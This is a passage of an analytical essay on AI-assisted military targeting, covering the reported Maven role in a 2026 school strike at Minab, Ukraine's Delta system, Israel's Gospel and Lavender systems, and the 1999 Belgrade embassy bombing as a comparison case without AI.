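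In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) presents similar points as the Pentagon investigators' findings, but the Pentagon has not released any findings to compare them with.

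Both accounts trace the mistake to an old record that people failed to correct, but they conflict over whether Maven also contributed. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the software returned a stale entry as a recommendation, which made the entry look newer and better supported than it was. That would be automation bias that began with bad data rather than a bad algorithm. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because people needed software to flag that the building's label was about ten years out of date, not to recognise the building.

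Albergotti has a point that software could have flagged the school for a person to check by comparing each target with recent images and public maps. Reviewers could also have asked for an automated comparison of the images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. AI can therefore repeat an old error or expose it, depending on whether its designers have it search for targets or for reasons to take them off the list.

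The headquarters was also short of staff to foresee civilian harm. ProPublica reported that Central Command's team for reducing such harm had shrunk from ten people to one, though a handful of posts were refilled for the Iran campaign. According to Bloomberg's sources, these specialists did not assess the school before the strike. Their absence weakened the forecast of the attack's effects, whatever part Maven played.

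A fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The finding about the aim point is consistent with the reports of old data, since officers can aim precisely at a building they have misidentified. It does not establish what those officers knew, which bears on the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The 2019 note and the reported warnings suggest that more was feasible.

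Several facts needed to settle the matter are still missing. Outsiders have not established whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional US military procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. The public also doesn't know what Maven's screen showed about the age of the record, how long anyone looked at it, or who approved the strike. In July, the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that a separate intelligence review had also been delayed. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date for the main investigation. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections to release it.

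### The September hearing on the speed of targeting

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their concern that targeting could move faster than people can check it.

Admiral Cooper gave the military's standing answer in March, when he said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said much the same about Minab. He believed that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the decision. This is probably true, but it does not answer the witnesses' doubt that approval is enough, since the Patriot crew also made the final decision to fire on the Tornado.

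Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

Time pressure explains less at Minab than it did in 2003. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming at them, whereas the United States chose the day it attacked Iran. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare a target's record with recent images and public maps, checking 1,000 fixed targets would take 500 hours, or little more than a week for ten people. Maven reportedly cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and Central Command could have used some of the time saved to check the targets again.

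Checking a target list becomes more important as the list grows. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days. Even if 99.9 per cent of the entries on a list that long were right, about three would be wrong, and any of them could be a school.

### Delta in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta began as a volunteer project and became an official military system in 2023. It puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared map that units at different levels can open on ordinary devices. A company commander and a brigade staff see the same map, so each can learn what the other has found and plan around it. Much of Delta's value comes from sharing information, not from AI, although the defence ministry has added software that finds vehicles in drone video.

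The ministry has said that its recognition software, Avengers, spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. It has not published how many of these were decoys or duplicates, or how many real vehicles the software missed. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was speaking of drones that pick their own targets, not of Delta, but both depend on recognising vehicles that the enemy is trying to hide. His remark is more believable because a manufacturer has little reason to understate what such technology can do.

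Russia has targeted access to Delta as well as the picture it shows. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that someone had used a compromised defence ministry email account to send Delta's users false warnings about their security certificates. Users who followed the instructions installed software that stole their files. An intruder with a soldier's login may learn what the Ukrainians know, and perhaps add false reports, without having to defeat any AI.

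Delta is the best public example of a command system working against a capable enemy who adapts to it. It has survived years of attacks and spread through the Ukrainian forces, which is good evidence that commanders find it useful. It is harder to say how much it improved their decisions, because Ukraine also gained drones, longer-range weapons and experience in the same period.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

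Israel's systems are much more sharply disputed. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites as targets, and Lavender deals with people. Most of what is public about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers as sources. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the investigation's main claims.

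| Question | The IDF's account | The officers' account |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people to attack | A system that rated people and at one point marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants |
| How do people check its output? | Analysts examine each target independently, under the law and IDF rules | Some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly confirming that it was a man |
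| How often is it wrong? | The IDF has published no rate | About 10 per cent of the time, according to a check of a sample |
| How do officers weigh civilian harm? | They assess each strike individually | Early in the war, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant |

The two accounts overlap more than their language suggests. Both say that software compiles information about individuals and that people review it before a strike. They disagree mainly about how the army used the result. A database that ranks people remains a research tool if officers start a fresh inquiry each time, but it becomes a target list in practice if tired officers approve whatever is at the top.

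If a tenth of the 37,000 labels were wrong, as the officers' figures suggest, about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. Checking the whole list at 20 seconds per person would take only about 206 hours. These totals go beyond the evidence, because the officers' sample may not represent the full list, and not everyone on the list was attacked. Several officers' accounts agree on important points, but outsiders cannot test them against the IDF's unpublished logs.

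Gospel is less disputed, since the IDF itself has advertised its speed. In November 2023 it described a system that quickly produces recommendations for an analyst to compare with his own findings. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said earlier that year that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war the new methods produced 100 a day. A commander cannot tell from these counts whether the hundredth target mattered as much as the first, or whether striking it brought the end of the war closer.

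According to the officers, commanders set the limit on civilian deaths, not the software. If this is right, Lavender identified people and the army then applied a permissive limit to them. Better software would not have changed that limit, and a system that followed its commander's intent perfectly would have applied it more widely.

### The missing comparison without AI

Mistakes like the one at Minab can happen without AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had located it wrongly. The check on the target relied on military databases that still showed the embassy at its old address, although it had moved in 1996. An intelligence officer doubted the target, but the warning did not reach the right person and the attack went ahead.

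The Belgrade bombing shows that the error at Minab could have happened without Maven, but not that Maven made no difference. To judge whether it did, investigators would have to know whether a staff working by hand would have put the school on the first day's list, and whether they would have examined it for longer. Investigators would also need the number of targets that people removed because software flagged a problem. Such successes leave no visible evidence and armies seldom publish them, so a record built from disasters is bound to make these systems look worse than they are. Claims by suppliers and headquarters make them look better than they are.

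The Pentagon could make part of this comparison without another war by giving old target lists, including the one that contained the school, to separate teams with and without Maven. Investigators already know which entries were wrong, so they could count how many each team caught and how many valid targets it removed. They could publish the rates without naming any sites.

How a staff responds when the enemy is actively misleading its software would remain the hardest thing to learn. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft without any Iraqi deception. In Minab, the misleading information came from an American database. The published accounts of Gaza describe how Israeli officers used their own systems and contain little about attempts to deceive them. Only Ukraine provides a long contest in which one side keeps changing its camouflage, jamming and intrusions to stop the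 other from seeing the battlefield accurately, and both armies have good reason to hide how well that works.
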